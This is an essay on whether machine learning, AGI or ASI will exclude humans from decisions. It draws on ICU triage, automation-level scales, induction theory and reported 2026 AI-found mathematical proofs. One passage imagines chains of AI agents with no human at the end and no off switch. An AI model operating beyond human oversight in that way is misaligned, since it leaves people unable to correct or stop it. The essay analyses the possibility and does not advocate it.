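# Will machine learning, AGI or ASI exclude humans from decision making?

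## What a decision consists of and what exclusion would mean

Automated decision-making is the use of computers to make, or help make, choices that people would otherwise make. Welfare agencies use it to profile claimants, American courts consult risk scores before trial and at sentencing, and trading firms use programs to place orders. Many newer systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its rule from past examples instead of following one written by a programmer. As these systems improve, people ask whether human judgement (a person's assessment of a case, reached without a fixed formula) will stay necessary, or whether machines will make every decision.

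In 1960 Herbert Simon, who later won both the Turing Award and the Nobel Prize in economics, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) quotes more of the passage, in which Simon also predicted that people would keep plenty of work, namely jobs in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of unprogrammed problem-solving, and face-to-face services. He made separate forecasts about what machines could do and what people would go on doing.

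Full exclusion, the most extreme outcome, would mean that no human choice, approval, veto or goal setting affects what happens. A computer can make a decision without excluding humans to this extent, because people may still set its goals or be able to veto the result.

### The parts of a decision

To decide is to choose an action from a set of options, based on beliefs about their outcomes and a ranking of those outcomes. When a hospital decides whom to admit to intensive care, for example, somebody has to frame the problem, list the options, predict the outcome of each, evaluate those outcomes, choose, and answer for the result.

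Framing the question comes before any medical judgement. When beds are free, the question is whether a patient would benefit from intensive care and wants it, and doctors can settle that with the patient or the family. When the unit is full, the question becomes which of several patients gets the bed. *Admission to intensive care*, a paper on shared decision-making with very old patients, accepts that the patient's wishes then count for less. The options are intensive care, an ordinary ward, or perhaps a ward bed with closer monitoring. *Triage of Critically Ill Patients* narrows them by reserving intensive care for people who can expect to benefit and whom a normal ward cannot treat. Under this rule, doctors turn away patients who are too well or too sick, even when beds are empty.

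Prediction is an estimate of what will happen, or of what would happen if the hospital took a given action. Here it is mostly an estimate of the chance of survival and the number of days in the unit, and doctors find both hard to predict. *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice* describes a simulation in which hospital teams had to judge, among other things, whether two patients' chances of survival differed by 20%. The teams regularly disagreed. Several intensive care specialists said they struggled to predict how an individual patient's illness would progress. One team gave up on the comparison and proposed drawing lots for the fifth and sixth beds.

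Evaluation is the step of deciding how good or bad each outcome is. Economists writing on AI, including Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, call it "judgement". *Admission to intensive care* lists values that doctors hold at the same time, such as preserving life, using resources well, respecting autonomy and protecting the vulnerable, and notes that a shortage forces them to give some up. It also raises the argument that a random draw would be the fairest method for the individual patient. Anyone who accepts that argument has little use for a better forecast of survival, because the draw does not depend on it.

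Decision theory gives the choosing step an exact form. In Dominitz and Manski's version, the decision maker has a set of actions *C*, a set of possible states of the world *S*, and a welfare function *w*(*c*, *s*) that scores each action in each state. She would like to maximise *w*(*c*, *s\**), where *s\** is the true state, but she does not know *s\**. She can drop any dominated action, meaning one for which some alternative does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. No rule for choosing among the remaining actions is best in general. A Bayesian decision maker assigns probabilities to the states and chooses the action with the highest average score. Under maximin, she chooses the action with the best worst case. Under minimax regret, she chooses the action whose largest shortfall, measured against the best action in each state, is smallest.

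An example with invented numbers shows how the parts of a decision can be separated. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has a 50% chance of deteriorating overnight, and the hospital scores outcomes from 0 to 100. Admitting the patient to the last free bed subtracts 20 points for the harm to the next patient, who finds the unit full.

| Action | Patient deteriorates | Patient stays stable |
|---|---|---|
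| Admit, other beds free | 60 | 70 |
| Admit to the last bed | 40 | 50 |
| Keep on the ward | 20 | 95 |

With other beds free, admission averages 65 and the ward 57.5, and all three rules favour admission. With one bed left, admission averages only 45, so the Bayesian rule favours the ward. Minimax regret also favours the ward, where the largest regret is 20, compared with 45 for admission. Maximin still favours admission, because the worst case is 40 with admission and 20 on the ward. The forecast is 50% in both situations; only the evaluation differs. A perfect forecast would make the rules agree, but it would not determine how much the hospital's last bed is worth.

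Much of a decision is made before any calculation starts. Dominitz and Manski call choosing a welfare function a "metachoice", which the decision maker makes before considering any action. The lists of actions and of possible states of the world must also be ready before the calculation. They think intelligence shows mainly in how the list of states is drawn up, because an intelligent decision maker neither assumes knowledge she lacks nor discards credible information.

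Last, somebody answers for the result. The intensivist has to state whether a patient is eligible, and a family that gets a refusal can ask that doctor why. People may still do all of this badly. *Applying journey mapping and human-centered design to improve critical care delivery* reports that, in design workshops at an American veterans' hospital, staff said admissions varied with things unrelated to the patient's needs, such as the clinician's preference. They attributed much of this variation to the lack of explicit criteria.

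Other writers divide decisions differently. *Understanding the Legacy of Herbert Simon to Decision Support Systems* (Pomerol and Adam, 2008) lists Simon's four phases as intelligence (roughly, finding out that there is a problem), design, choice and review. Digitopoly's *A Simple Tool to Start Making Decisions with the Help of AI* (2018) uses the headings prediction, judgment, action and outcome to analyse a home alarm. The choice of list matters because a decision looks closer to full automation when the list starts with prediction than when it starts with finding the problem.

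### Degrees of human involvement

Recent triage models perform only the prediction step of a decision. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models for triage patients* (Liu, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 189,167 emergency patients to compare nine learning algorithms for predicting who would go to intensive care. The version that used vital signs, demographics, medical history and the patient's main complaint did best. Its target was the doctors' decision to admit, however, rather than whether the patient benefited from admission. The model in *Machine learning-based triage model for elderly traumatic brain injury patients* has the same kind of target. The paper presents it as decision support and warns against using it to move a fixed share of patients out of intensive care before someone has checked it against deaths, neurological decline and the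 need for surgery. This caution makes sense because past admissions reflect both doctors' forecasts and their values, and a model trained to reproduce those admissions learns both.

How far to automate each step is a separate question, and engineers have had a scale for it for decades. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) built on an earlier list of ten levels. The textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) lists all ten, and the right-hand column below applies them to the hospital.

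| Level | What the computer does | In intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Doctors decide alone |
| 2–4 | Offers all options, a shortlist, or one suggestion | Software ranks the patients or proposes one |
| 5 | Acts if a person approves | Software books the bed once a doctor confirms |
| 6 | Acts unless a person objects in time | Software books the bed after ten minutes without a veto |
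| 7–9 | Acts, then informs people always, on request, or when it so decides | Doctors hear of the admission afterwards, if at all |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people | No doctor has any influence on the admission |

The model has four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting), and designers can set the level of each separately. A hospital could automate the analysis completely and leave the decision at level 1. The biggest step is from analysis to decision, because a system that selects actions must contain assumptions about costs and values, as Hornbæk and colleagues point out. In the example above, those assumptions are the 20 points for the last bed. If a hospital board chose that figure, people still influence every admission, even at level 10, so they are not fully excluded.

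The ten levels cover one decision at a time and leave out who set the goal. A newer scale for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, comes closer to filling these gaps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It illustrates them with a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. An operator plans the work and asks the agent for summaries. A collaborator edits the agent's plan and can take over any part of it. A consultant comments and asks for changes but cannot take control. An approver hears from the agent only when it hits an obstacle, such as a login screen, or needs approval for something consequential. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

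Even the top of this scale is not full exclusion, because the observer made the original request and holds the off switch. However, Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so a long chain of agents might have a person only at its far end. If there were nobody there and nobody held a switch, the exclusion would be complete. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but its source dates from 2025 and may be out of date.

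Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action. On the scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, however, autonomy rises with the generality of the system, according to *Defining AI Agents*. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, goes further than Feng and colleagues and treats human control and automation as two separate dimensions, both of which a good design can raise. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and lets the surgeon cut more precisely. This seems right about tools, but it helps less with a single choice such as who gets bed six, where either a person can change the outcome or nobody can. A doctor's place in the procedure doesn't prove much by itself either. If the doctor's signature never changes an admission, the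 approval is nominal and the doctor is already excluded from that decision.

### Machine learning, AGI and ASI

In machine learning, a program fits a rule to data and applies it to new cases, a kind of inference philosophers call induction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) one that far exceeds them. Neither term has an agreed definition. Dominitz and Manski cite a 2024 article in *The Economist* which found that few definitions of AGI attract consensus, though most involve a model that can outperform people at most tasks, including making coffee. Those definitions set a higher threshold than matching humans and extend beyond cognitive tasks.

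Dominitz and Manski think AI researchers use "ASI" to mean something stronger than speed or accuracy, namely a point after which AI can improve itself without end and without human intervention. Defining ASI that way assumes part of the answer, because the definition already excludes humans from the AI's self-improvement. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, proposed in 2007 to measure intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They averaged performance over environments and gave simpler ones more weight. Dominitz and Manski reject this weighting because they know of no serious reason to think simple environments are more likely. More importantly for the present question, a system could score arbitrarily high on this measure with goals that people gave it.

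### The argument for full exclusion

One can state the case that people will drop out of decisions altogether in four premises.

1. Learning systems will predict better than people in every domain.
2. People will then add nothing to the prediction.
3. Machines can learn evaluation too.
4. Nothing else requires that a person decide.

If all four premises hold, no decision needs a person, but each can fail on its own. Premise 1 covers every domain, so one lasting exception would refute it. Dominitz and Manski offer a possible exception in questions where some of the relevant data is missing. They see no indication so far that the dominant kind of machine learning will outperform people there, which leaves open whether another design would. Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, since a worse forecaster may still know something the better one doesn't. Feng and colleagues give premise 2 some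 support, observing that when material is too complex for users to follow, involving them may introduce errors that the agent alone would have avoided. Premise 4 would fail if there were a single good reason of law, responsibility or legitimacy to keep a person in some decision.

The argument depends on premise 3 more than its place in the list suggests. Even if machines forecast everything perfectly without human help, people could still decide what the forecasts are for, and full exclusion rules out human goal setting too. The triage models that imitate past admissions do learn evaluations of a kind, because they learn whatever values doctors applied, including the preferences that staff at the veterans' hospital complained about. Whether this kind of learning satisfies premise 3 is open to dispute.

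A separate argument, based on competition, reaches a similar conclusion without any of these premises. Hornbæk and colleagues describe a popular strategy, maximum automation, under which designers hand over every task that a machine can do in order to save money or work faster. Suppose one hospital lets software sort its admissions and employs fewer specialists at night. A rival with the same income per patient then has higher costs, and has to copy the arrangement or find the money elsewhere. The software can be worse than the specialists, as long as it saves the hospital more than its mistakes cost, and some of those mistakes will harm patients rather than the hospital's finances. The argument does assume real competition and no law or agreement that stops hospitals from automating in this way. Hornbæk and colleagues also mention an old difficulty with the strategy, the "irony of automation".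 People are left with the tasks that designers could not automate, and as automation nears its maximum the remaining operator becomes more critical, because errors may go unchecked until that person steps in. A firm that cuts the last operator to save a salary therefore also removes this check on errors.

### Not needed, ought not to decide, will not decide

The two arguments support different claims. The four premises, if true, show that people are not needed. Competition, if strong enough, means that people will not decide. Neither argument shows that people ought not to decide. Each of these three claims can be true while the other two are false.

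People can be unnecessary for an accurate decision and still be the ones who should make it. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half genuine and half fake. A simple classifier trained on 80% of the reviews labelled 87% of the rest correctly, while earlier work had found that people did no better than chance. Accuracy on this task therefore did not require a human, though the result is old and narrow, and Lai and Tan warn against reading much into the 87% figure. They still left the final decision to people in all their experiments because they thought that a government, for instance, should not have the authority to block information automatically. They also mention the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling that a risk score should not determine whether an offender goes to prison.

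The drunk driver is the opposite case. He shouldn't decide whether to drive home, but he is still needed because an ordinary car can't drive itself, and he may well drive unless something stops him. Shneiderman gives an ignition lock that tests the driver's breath and keeps the engine off if he is drunk as an example of curbing excessive human control.

People can also be excluded from decisions that they were needed for and should have made. Shneiderman's example is the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed that the software could not fail, so they left it out of the manual, and the pilots had no training in switching to manual override. Two airliners crashed. The software had taken over the decision because a company designed the aircraft that way, not because a machine had become better than a pilot.

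All three claims hold for an airbag at the moment of impact, because no person could act in time, none should try, and none does. But engineers decided beforehand how hard a collision must be to set off the airbag.

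## Machine learning as induction

The first premise of the argument for full exclusion, that learning systems will predict better than people in every domain, depends on how much such systems can get out of data. In supervised learning, the most common method, somebody collects examples that each pair an input *x* (a patient's vital signs, say) with a label *y* (whether the patient got worse). The programmer picks a family of candidate rules for turning inputs into labels, and a loss function that puts a number on each mistake. The program then searches the family for the rule *f* with the lowest average loss on the *n* examples:

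average error = [loss(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + loss(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)] / *n*

In a neural network, the candidate rules differ only in the values of a very large set of adjustable numbers. The program starts with random values and measures its error on a batch of examples. It calculates how a small change in each number would affect the error, adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the procedure many thousands of times. The first stage of training a language model works the same way, with a stretch of text as the input and the next word as the label.

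Low error on old examples is not enough. A program that simply stored every record would make no mistakes about past patients and would have no answer for a new one. The hospital cares about the error on new patients, which statisticians estimate from the old ones by assuming that both are independent draws from the same source. This assumption lets them prove how far off the estimate is likely to be. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of somebody who tests 100 million models on 20,000 examples kept out of training and picks the best. With a probability above 99%, the chosen model's error on new cases will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error in the test. The gap stays this small because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. The guarantee no longer applies if new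 patients differ from those in the records, which engineers call distribution shift.

### Hume's problem and Goodman's riddle

Nothing in the data proves that new cases will resemble old ones. The Scottish philosopher David Hume raised this problem in 1748, and *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) presents his argument as a dilemma. Logic alone cannot show that bread, which has nourished people so far, will do so tomorrow, because a world in which it stops contains no contradiction. Experience cannot show it either, because arguing that the future will resemble the past since it always has done so assumes the principle to be proved. A hospital that trusts its model because it did well last year is reasoning in this circle, as is a hospital that trusts its senior doctor for the same reason.

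In 1954 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman added a second difficulty. An object counts as "grue" if it is green and somebody examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first rule implies that the emeralds miners dig up in 2030 will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

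Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words people start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" does not show that the word is artificial. Suppose people grew up with "grue" and with "bleen", which means blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. They would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise, and to them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition. Hume asked why anyone should expect patterns to continue. Even somebody who is sure that they do still faces Goodman's riddle, because she has to know which patterns to expect. Every learner, human or machine, needs some preference among the rules that fit its data equally well. Computer scientists call this preference an inductive bias, or inductive assumption.

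### The no-free-lunch theorem

A small example with invented patients gives the riddle exact numbers. A hospital records three yes-or-no facts about each arrival: low oxygen, fever, and age over 70. That makes eight kinds of patient. Assume, unrealistically, that all patients of one kind fare the same, so each kind has one correct label, "worse" or "stable". The hospital has seen five kinds. Patients with low oxygen and no fever got worse, whether young or old. Patients with normal oxygen stayed stable if they had neither fever nor advanced age, or only one of the two. The hospital has yet to see three kinds:

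- A: fever and age over 70, with normal oxygen
- B: low oxygen and fever, in a younger patient
- C: all three

There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to fill in the missing labels, and all of them fit the records perfectly. One learner adopts the obvious rule that patients with low oxygen get worse. Another makes the same predictions for the five known kinds of patient but the opposite predictions for A, B and C.

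| Truth about A, B, C | Obvious rule: correct answers | Reversed rule: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| stable, stable, stable | 1 | 2 |
| stable, stable, worse | 2 | 1 |
| stable, worse, stable | 2 | 1 |
| stable, worse, worse | 3 | 0 |
| worse, stable, stable | 0 | 3 |
| worse, stable, worse | 1 | 2 |
| worse, worse, stable | 1 | 2 |
| worse, worse, worse | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 out of 3 | 1.5 out of 3 |

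Any other set of three guesses has the same average, because each of A, B and C gets worse in four of the eight rows.

David Wolpert proved the general theorem in the 1990s. If every possible labelling counts equally, every learning algorithm gets half of the unseen yes-or-no cases right on average. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Engineers often hold back part of the data and choose the method that does best on it, which is called cross-validation. On Wolpert's reading, they have no more formal justification for this than for choosing the method that does worst.

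This result depends mainly on the condition "if every possible labelling counts equally". Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that equal counting amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything, because after any number of examples the next label is still a coin toss. Wolpert answered that anyone who prefers another weighting has to justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he has not justified his own, and that it is unclear what it means to assign probabilities to all possible learning situations. They keep a weaker theorem that needs no weighting. For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. In the fifth row of the table, for example, the obvious rule gets everything wrong and the reversed rule gets everything right.

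### Whether the theorem makes people necessary

Goldblum and colleagues complain that people often cite these theorems as proof that nobody can automate much of machine learning or science. The argument is that no algorithm suits every problem, so a person must look at each problem and choose an algorithm for it.

As it stands, this inference fails, because people learn by induction too. A doctor who guesses about A, B and C also averages 1.5 out of 3. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the theorems cover only formal procedures, and might not apply to everyday or scientific reasoning if parts of it cannot be turned into rules. That exemption does not help the doctor here, because the table counts only whether her three guesses are right, not whether they came from a formula or a feeling. She can beat the average only by knowing something that is not in the five records, such as how fever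 affects breathing. A machine can use such knowledge too if its training data included medical textbooks.

The assumptions still have to come from somewhere. Today many of them come from people, who choose which facts to record, what counts as the label, and which family of rules to search. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think most standard algorithms are more accurately described as taking two inputs, the data and a model that contains the user's assumptions about the problem. A Bayesian program, for instance, produces nothing until somebody gives it a prior, which is a set of starting probabilities. But the theorem doesn't require a person to be the source of the assumptions, and people get their own from evolution, upbringing and schooling.

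Machines can also do part of the choosing between models. In one experiment, Goldblum and colleagues combined two image classifiers, a small network that does well with little data and a large one that does well with a lot. They added a penalty that favoured the small network wherever it fitted the examples. The combination worked well with both small and large amounts of data, so nobody had to choose between the two. A program can also test millions of candidate models on held-out data, as in the calculation with 100 million models. People still write the list of candidates, but they do not have to be present when the hospital admits a patient years later. The need for assumptions is therefore much better evidence that people helped to create a system than that each of its decisions needs a person.

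### Structure, justification and simplicity

If learners need assumptions, the next question is whether any assumptions deserve trust. Goldblum and colleagues answer that the world has structure and that neural networks happen to suit it. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints the data. A million zeros have a very short program, but a list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the list itself. At most one string in 512 of a given length has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string. Wolpert counts all labellings equally, so his average is almost entirely over patternless data.

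Goldblum and colleagues, however, tested real tables and image collections, and could compress the labels of most of them to well below their original size. They also converted tables about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images and trained small image-recognition networks on them. The networks predicted well, although nothing in those tables resembles a picture. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that took longer formulas to generate. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, with random settings, produced repetitive sequences far more often than chance would.

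These are good reasons to stop citing the theorem against machine learning in practice. They do not answer Hume, since all the data compressed so far come from the past. They do not answer Goodman either, because although a compressible record contains some regularity, several regularities may compress it about equally well and still imply different predictions for the next case, as "green" and "grue" do.

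Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer a justification that needs weaker assumptions about the world. They borrow an argument from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who thought that Hume had confused the claim that every inductive inference needs some assumption with the claim that all of them need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. The first claim does not imply the second. The hospital therefore only has to defend a local assumption, for example that risk rises with a weighted sum of oxygen loss, fever and age. If that model is right, the standard methods provably do about as well as any method could, and there is no such proof for choosing the worst performer. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that the local assumption needs evidence, which rests on further assumptions, and that this regress may have no end. Nobody knows how to check whether nature is uniform, but a hospital can check whether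 fever adds to risk.

The most popular assumption is Occam's razor, which says to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), Sterkenburg accepts that this preference has no absolute justification, because every family of rules, simple or not, does badly in some situation. He defends simplicity as a means to an end. A learner with a limited number of examples can be fairly sure that the rule it picks from a small family is close to the best in that family. This is a reason to start with simple rules even if the truth is complicated.

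Dominitz and Manski, who objected to the extra weight that Legg and Hutter gave simple environments, are equally doubtful about favoring simple hypotheses, except where simplicity saves computing time. They observe that simple and complex things exist side by side, such as elementary particles and the galaxies they make up. They also object to the economist Milton Friedman's 1953 advice that scientists settle on one hypothesis, even if they choose it for partly arbitrary reasons. Friedman did not explain why scientists should pick only one when they could report what each plausible hypothesis predicts. In the hospital, that would mean telling the doctors that the records do not settle A, B and C. New patients would soon fill those three gaps, but some other questions stay open however many records of the same kind arrive. Economists call these identification problems.

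Dominitz and Manski seem right that a hypothesis does not become more probable merely because it is short. Goldblum and colleagues' argument can still hold, as long as learners that favor short rules keep doing well where they can be tested. The disagreement matters most where testing is impossible, and a doctor who prefers simple explanations has no advantage over a machine in those cases.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

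In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for short programs into a complete method of prediction. The method gives every possible computer program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts 32 times as much as a 15-bit one. It discards every program whose output contradicts the data so far and combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights. If a computable process generates the data, the method's total error stays finite even over an endless series of predictions. The limit on this error is higher for processes that take a longer program to describe.

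Marcus Hutter, who with Shane Legg proposed the general measure of intelligence, added actions and rewards to Solomonoff's method in 2000 and called the resulting agent AIXI. At each step, AIXI uses the weighted programs to predict what it would observe and how much reward it would receive under each possible plan, then takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward. Its list of possible states of the world contains every computable one, so nobody has to draw up the list, and AIXI receives the evaluation as a number. If AIXI could exist, induction plus a reward would be enough for every decision and nobody would need to judge individual cases, but the theory takes the reward as given.

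Nobody can build AIXI, however. To find out which programs reproduce the data, a machine would have to know which programs eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine this. Engineers can build approximations, but these lose the guarantee, for a reason that Hilary Putnam gave in 1963 and that Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount. For any prediction program that a computer can run, writing down the opposite of its guess at each step produces a sequence that the program always gets wrong, even though a computer can generate the sequence and some other program predicts it perfectly. Every real machine therefore has the kind of blind spot that the no-free-lunch theorem describes, and Solomonoff's method avoids it only because no computer can run that method.

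A second objection is that the weights depend on the programming language, because the language determines how long each program is. In a language with a short word for "grue", the grue rule would be the simpler one. Solomonoff's defenders reply that changing the language alters all lengths by no more than a fixed amount, the size of a translator between the two languages, so enough data will swamp the difference. This is true for pure prediction, although collecting enough data may take longer than anybody can wait. For an agent that acts, even unlimited time may not help. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that some choices of language make AIXI predict a catastrophe if it departs from a fixed routine. It then never departs from the routine, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the prediction.

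AIXI weakens one argument for keeping people in decision making. AIXI cannot be built, but anyone who claims that induction and a goal can never produce a decision has to explain what else it lacks. However, the choice of language plays the same role in AIXI as a hospital's choice of model does in practice, and the mathematics does not determine that choice.

### Whether induction can produce new hypotheses

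In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson argues that machine learning is limited to induction, one of three kinds of inference that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Deduction draws out what premises already contain, induction generalises from cases, and abduction guesses an explanation for something surprising. Larson argues that abduction does not reduce to induction and that nobody knows how to program it.

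The discovery of Neptune shows what he has in mind. In the 1840s Uranus was not quite where astronomers' calculations put it. An astronomer could have added a correction to the tables and predicted its positions well enough. Urbain Le Verrier instead supposed that an unseen planet, which appeared nowhere in the records of Uranus's positions, was pulling on it, and he worked out where to look. Abduction like this produces guesses that somebody has to test. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by supposing another planet, which he called Vulcan and which does not exist.

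A 2025 experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues supports Larson's premise in almost the same setting. They trained a neural network on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions well, then adapted it to predict the forces between the bodies. The predicted forces did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the formula that best described them changed with the sample of solar systems. The network had apparently learned shortcuts that worked for positions. This is strong evidence that a network can predict well without learning the underlying law, though the experiment tested only one kind of network, trained in one way.

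Larson's conclusion is harder to defend, because machines can generate their own data. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. In self-play, it learns by playing against copies of itself. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind presented in 2017, learned the board game Go this way from the rules alone, and it beat the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It had seen no human games, so it could not have copied its strategy from them. But the rules of Go already fix every legal move and what counts as winning, so the program never had to invent a new kind of thing.

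Machines that run experiments come closer to what Le Verrier did. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a laboratory robot that King helped develop in the 2000s. Adam stored rival hypotheses and knowledge of yeast biology as logical statements. It chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with robotic equipment, and used the results to update the probability of each hypothesis. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own in this way. A successor, Eve, used a similar cycle to search for drugs. Even mechanical work can produce hypotheses. In 1986 Don Swanson connected publications on fish oil and blood viscosity with others on Raynaud's syndrome, although no publication had directly linked fish oil to the syndrome.

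Adam formed hypotheses in a vocabulary its builders had given it. King considers it an unresolved problem how a machine can change that vocabulary and invent concepts its designers never specified. He also thinks human scientists are still better at telling important questions from merely tractable ones. These concessions deserve some weight because King is enthusiastic about automating science. Larson can therefore still make a narrower claim, about new concepts rather than new hypotheses.

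### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics has since become the hardest test of that narrower claim. A finished proof is pure deduction, but finding one requires guessing which intermediate statements and constructions will lead to the goal. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step.

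A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks. Experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem exactly matches the statement in Mathlib. Several separate checking programs then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proven never to accept a false one. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). For the Riemann hypothesis, the first and third checks confirmed that the formal statement is the real problem, although Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* claims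 that no outsider has confirmed this.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the proof but has not decided whether to pay. Its president, Martin Bridson, noted that the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era", as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. The rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

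Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps. He is not yet an expert in those parts and warned that his summary of them might make no sense, so it is still unknown whether Claude invented a new concept. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that he and his colleagues were fairly sure a proof would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge does not claim to have found such ideas, and he expects most of the argument to become unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler route. Experts have got further in understanding an AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann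 Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that they have worked through that proof and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

For much of this proof, Claude proposed the steps that were worth checking, which until recently only people could do. A defender of Larson could say that this is search with a very good filter. The number theorist Frank Calegari offered a similar picture, in which Alpöge found the right volume in a library of all possible books. But blind search through such a library would never end, so the search depended on good proposals, whether or not making them counts as abduction.

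The year's other results vary in how thoroughly they have been checked. On 8 September OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, with a Lean version, that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time when a smooth external force sets the fluid in motion. Up to 10,000 AI agents worked on it at once for about 88 hours, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean code does not match the written paper. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger result that does not need the external force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle &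 fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had checked it.

Buckmaster also asked whether the drafts he had written with Alpöge had ended up in the training data. The two had worked on related problems for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the work before its release, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. If the drafts did contribute, the proof is weaker evidence that a machine can come up with an idea that is not in its training data.

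In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI said that a single agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until others can run the model. Later that month OpenAI announced a proof, in any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns turning a needle in as little space as possible. It also announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems, and released the model's output for both. Outsiders cannot judge a third proof, of 1,147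 pages on the mathematical foundations of particle physics, because OpenAI withheld it.

Lean makes mathematics unusually well suited to machine guesses. A model can propose thousands of wrong steps with little harm, because the software rejects every one. Scientists who work with yeast can come fairly close to this, because a failed experiment uses up only time and materials. But a hospital cannot try thousands of wrong treatments on a patient to find the one that works.

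## Questions that more data cannot settle

Because a hospital cannot try treatments freely, it has to learn mostly from its records. These show how each patient did on the treatment she got, but not how she would have done on another, or how patients turned away from intensive care would have done there. Another million records would have the same gaps, so the hospital faces an identification problem.

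Dominitz and Manski (September 2025, revised May 2026) ask whether machines will outdo people at identification problems, and they concentrate on missing data. Some data are missing because people do not provide them. In the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey, questions about income go unanswered more than 40% of the time, and the share of households that respond at all fell from almost 90% to 67% in a decade. Other data are impossible to collect, such as the outcome a patient would have had on a treatment she did not receive, which economists call a counterfactual outcome. Even a randomised trial cannot reveal it, although random assignment makes it reasonable to assume that the groups are alike. In real trials, some patients also drop out or do not follow the treatment.

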